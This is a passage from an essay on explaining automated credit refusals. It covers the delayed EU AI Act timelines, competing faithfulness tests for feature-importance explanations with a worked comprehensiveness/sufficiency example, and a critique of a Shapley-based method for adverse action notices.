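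The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date of application. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Credit assessment is in the earlier group. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on which systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Applicants may therefore be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

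### Choosing a test of faithfulness

The available tests of whether an explanation is accurate give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published criteria for judging explanations that list the important inputs or give each input an importance value. They describe each criterion by which altered inputs it compares with the actual one, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results into a score.

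The criteria fall into three groups. Correspondence criteria check whether the importance values predict or track changes in the model's output. Dependence criteria check whether the output changes when someone removes or alters the cited inputs. The third group checks whether the cited inputs are enough to support the output, or whether the output stays the same when someone alters the other inputs.

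The second and third families each include a measure that is easy to apply to Ana. If s is the model's score for the decision it made, then

comprehensiveness = s(all inputs) − s(inputs without the cited ones)

sufficiency = s(all inputs) − s(cited inputs only)

An explanation counts as faithful if its comprehensiveness score is high and its sufficiency score is low. Let s be 1 if the loan is refused and 0 if it is granted, and let removing a problem mean setting it to 0.

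| Problems cited in the letter | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 |
| Short file | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The letter that cites both problems scores highest on comprehensiveness, and all three letters score the same on sufficiency. Neither measure favours the letter that cites only missed payments, and the twin's scores are the same.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third from the correspondence family, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to an incomplete standard that the criteria share, rather than to measurement error or rival ideas of what faithfulness is. The standard requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but a list of inputs could mean either that the decision depended on them or that they were sufficient for it. Nobody can check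 the list until someone specifies which.

They recommend choosing a criterion that suits the explanation's use and publishing the choice with a justification, which can draw on the explanation's form, its purposes and the rules that govern it. As a test case, they examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse action notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

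A notice explains why the bank refused someone rather than approving them, so the procedure's reference should be close to the approval threshold. The procedure allows this, but the researchers' illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor.

The treatment of factors that work together is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons cites late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either cited one. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

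Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but fail in Ana's case. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that when either of two factors is enough for a penalty, such a ranking assigns no effect to either. They leave open how to choose between the approaches.

Their advice to justify the choice of test is sound, but all eight criteria use only the model's outputs. They mention but set aside a rival conception of faithfulness, which requires the model's internal computation to pass through the explanation. Regulation B's phrase "actually considered or scored" and the EU court's "actually applied" seem closer to that conception. An auditor testing Ana's letter against either phrase would have to read R or B as well as the decision.
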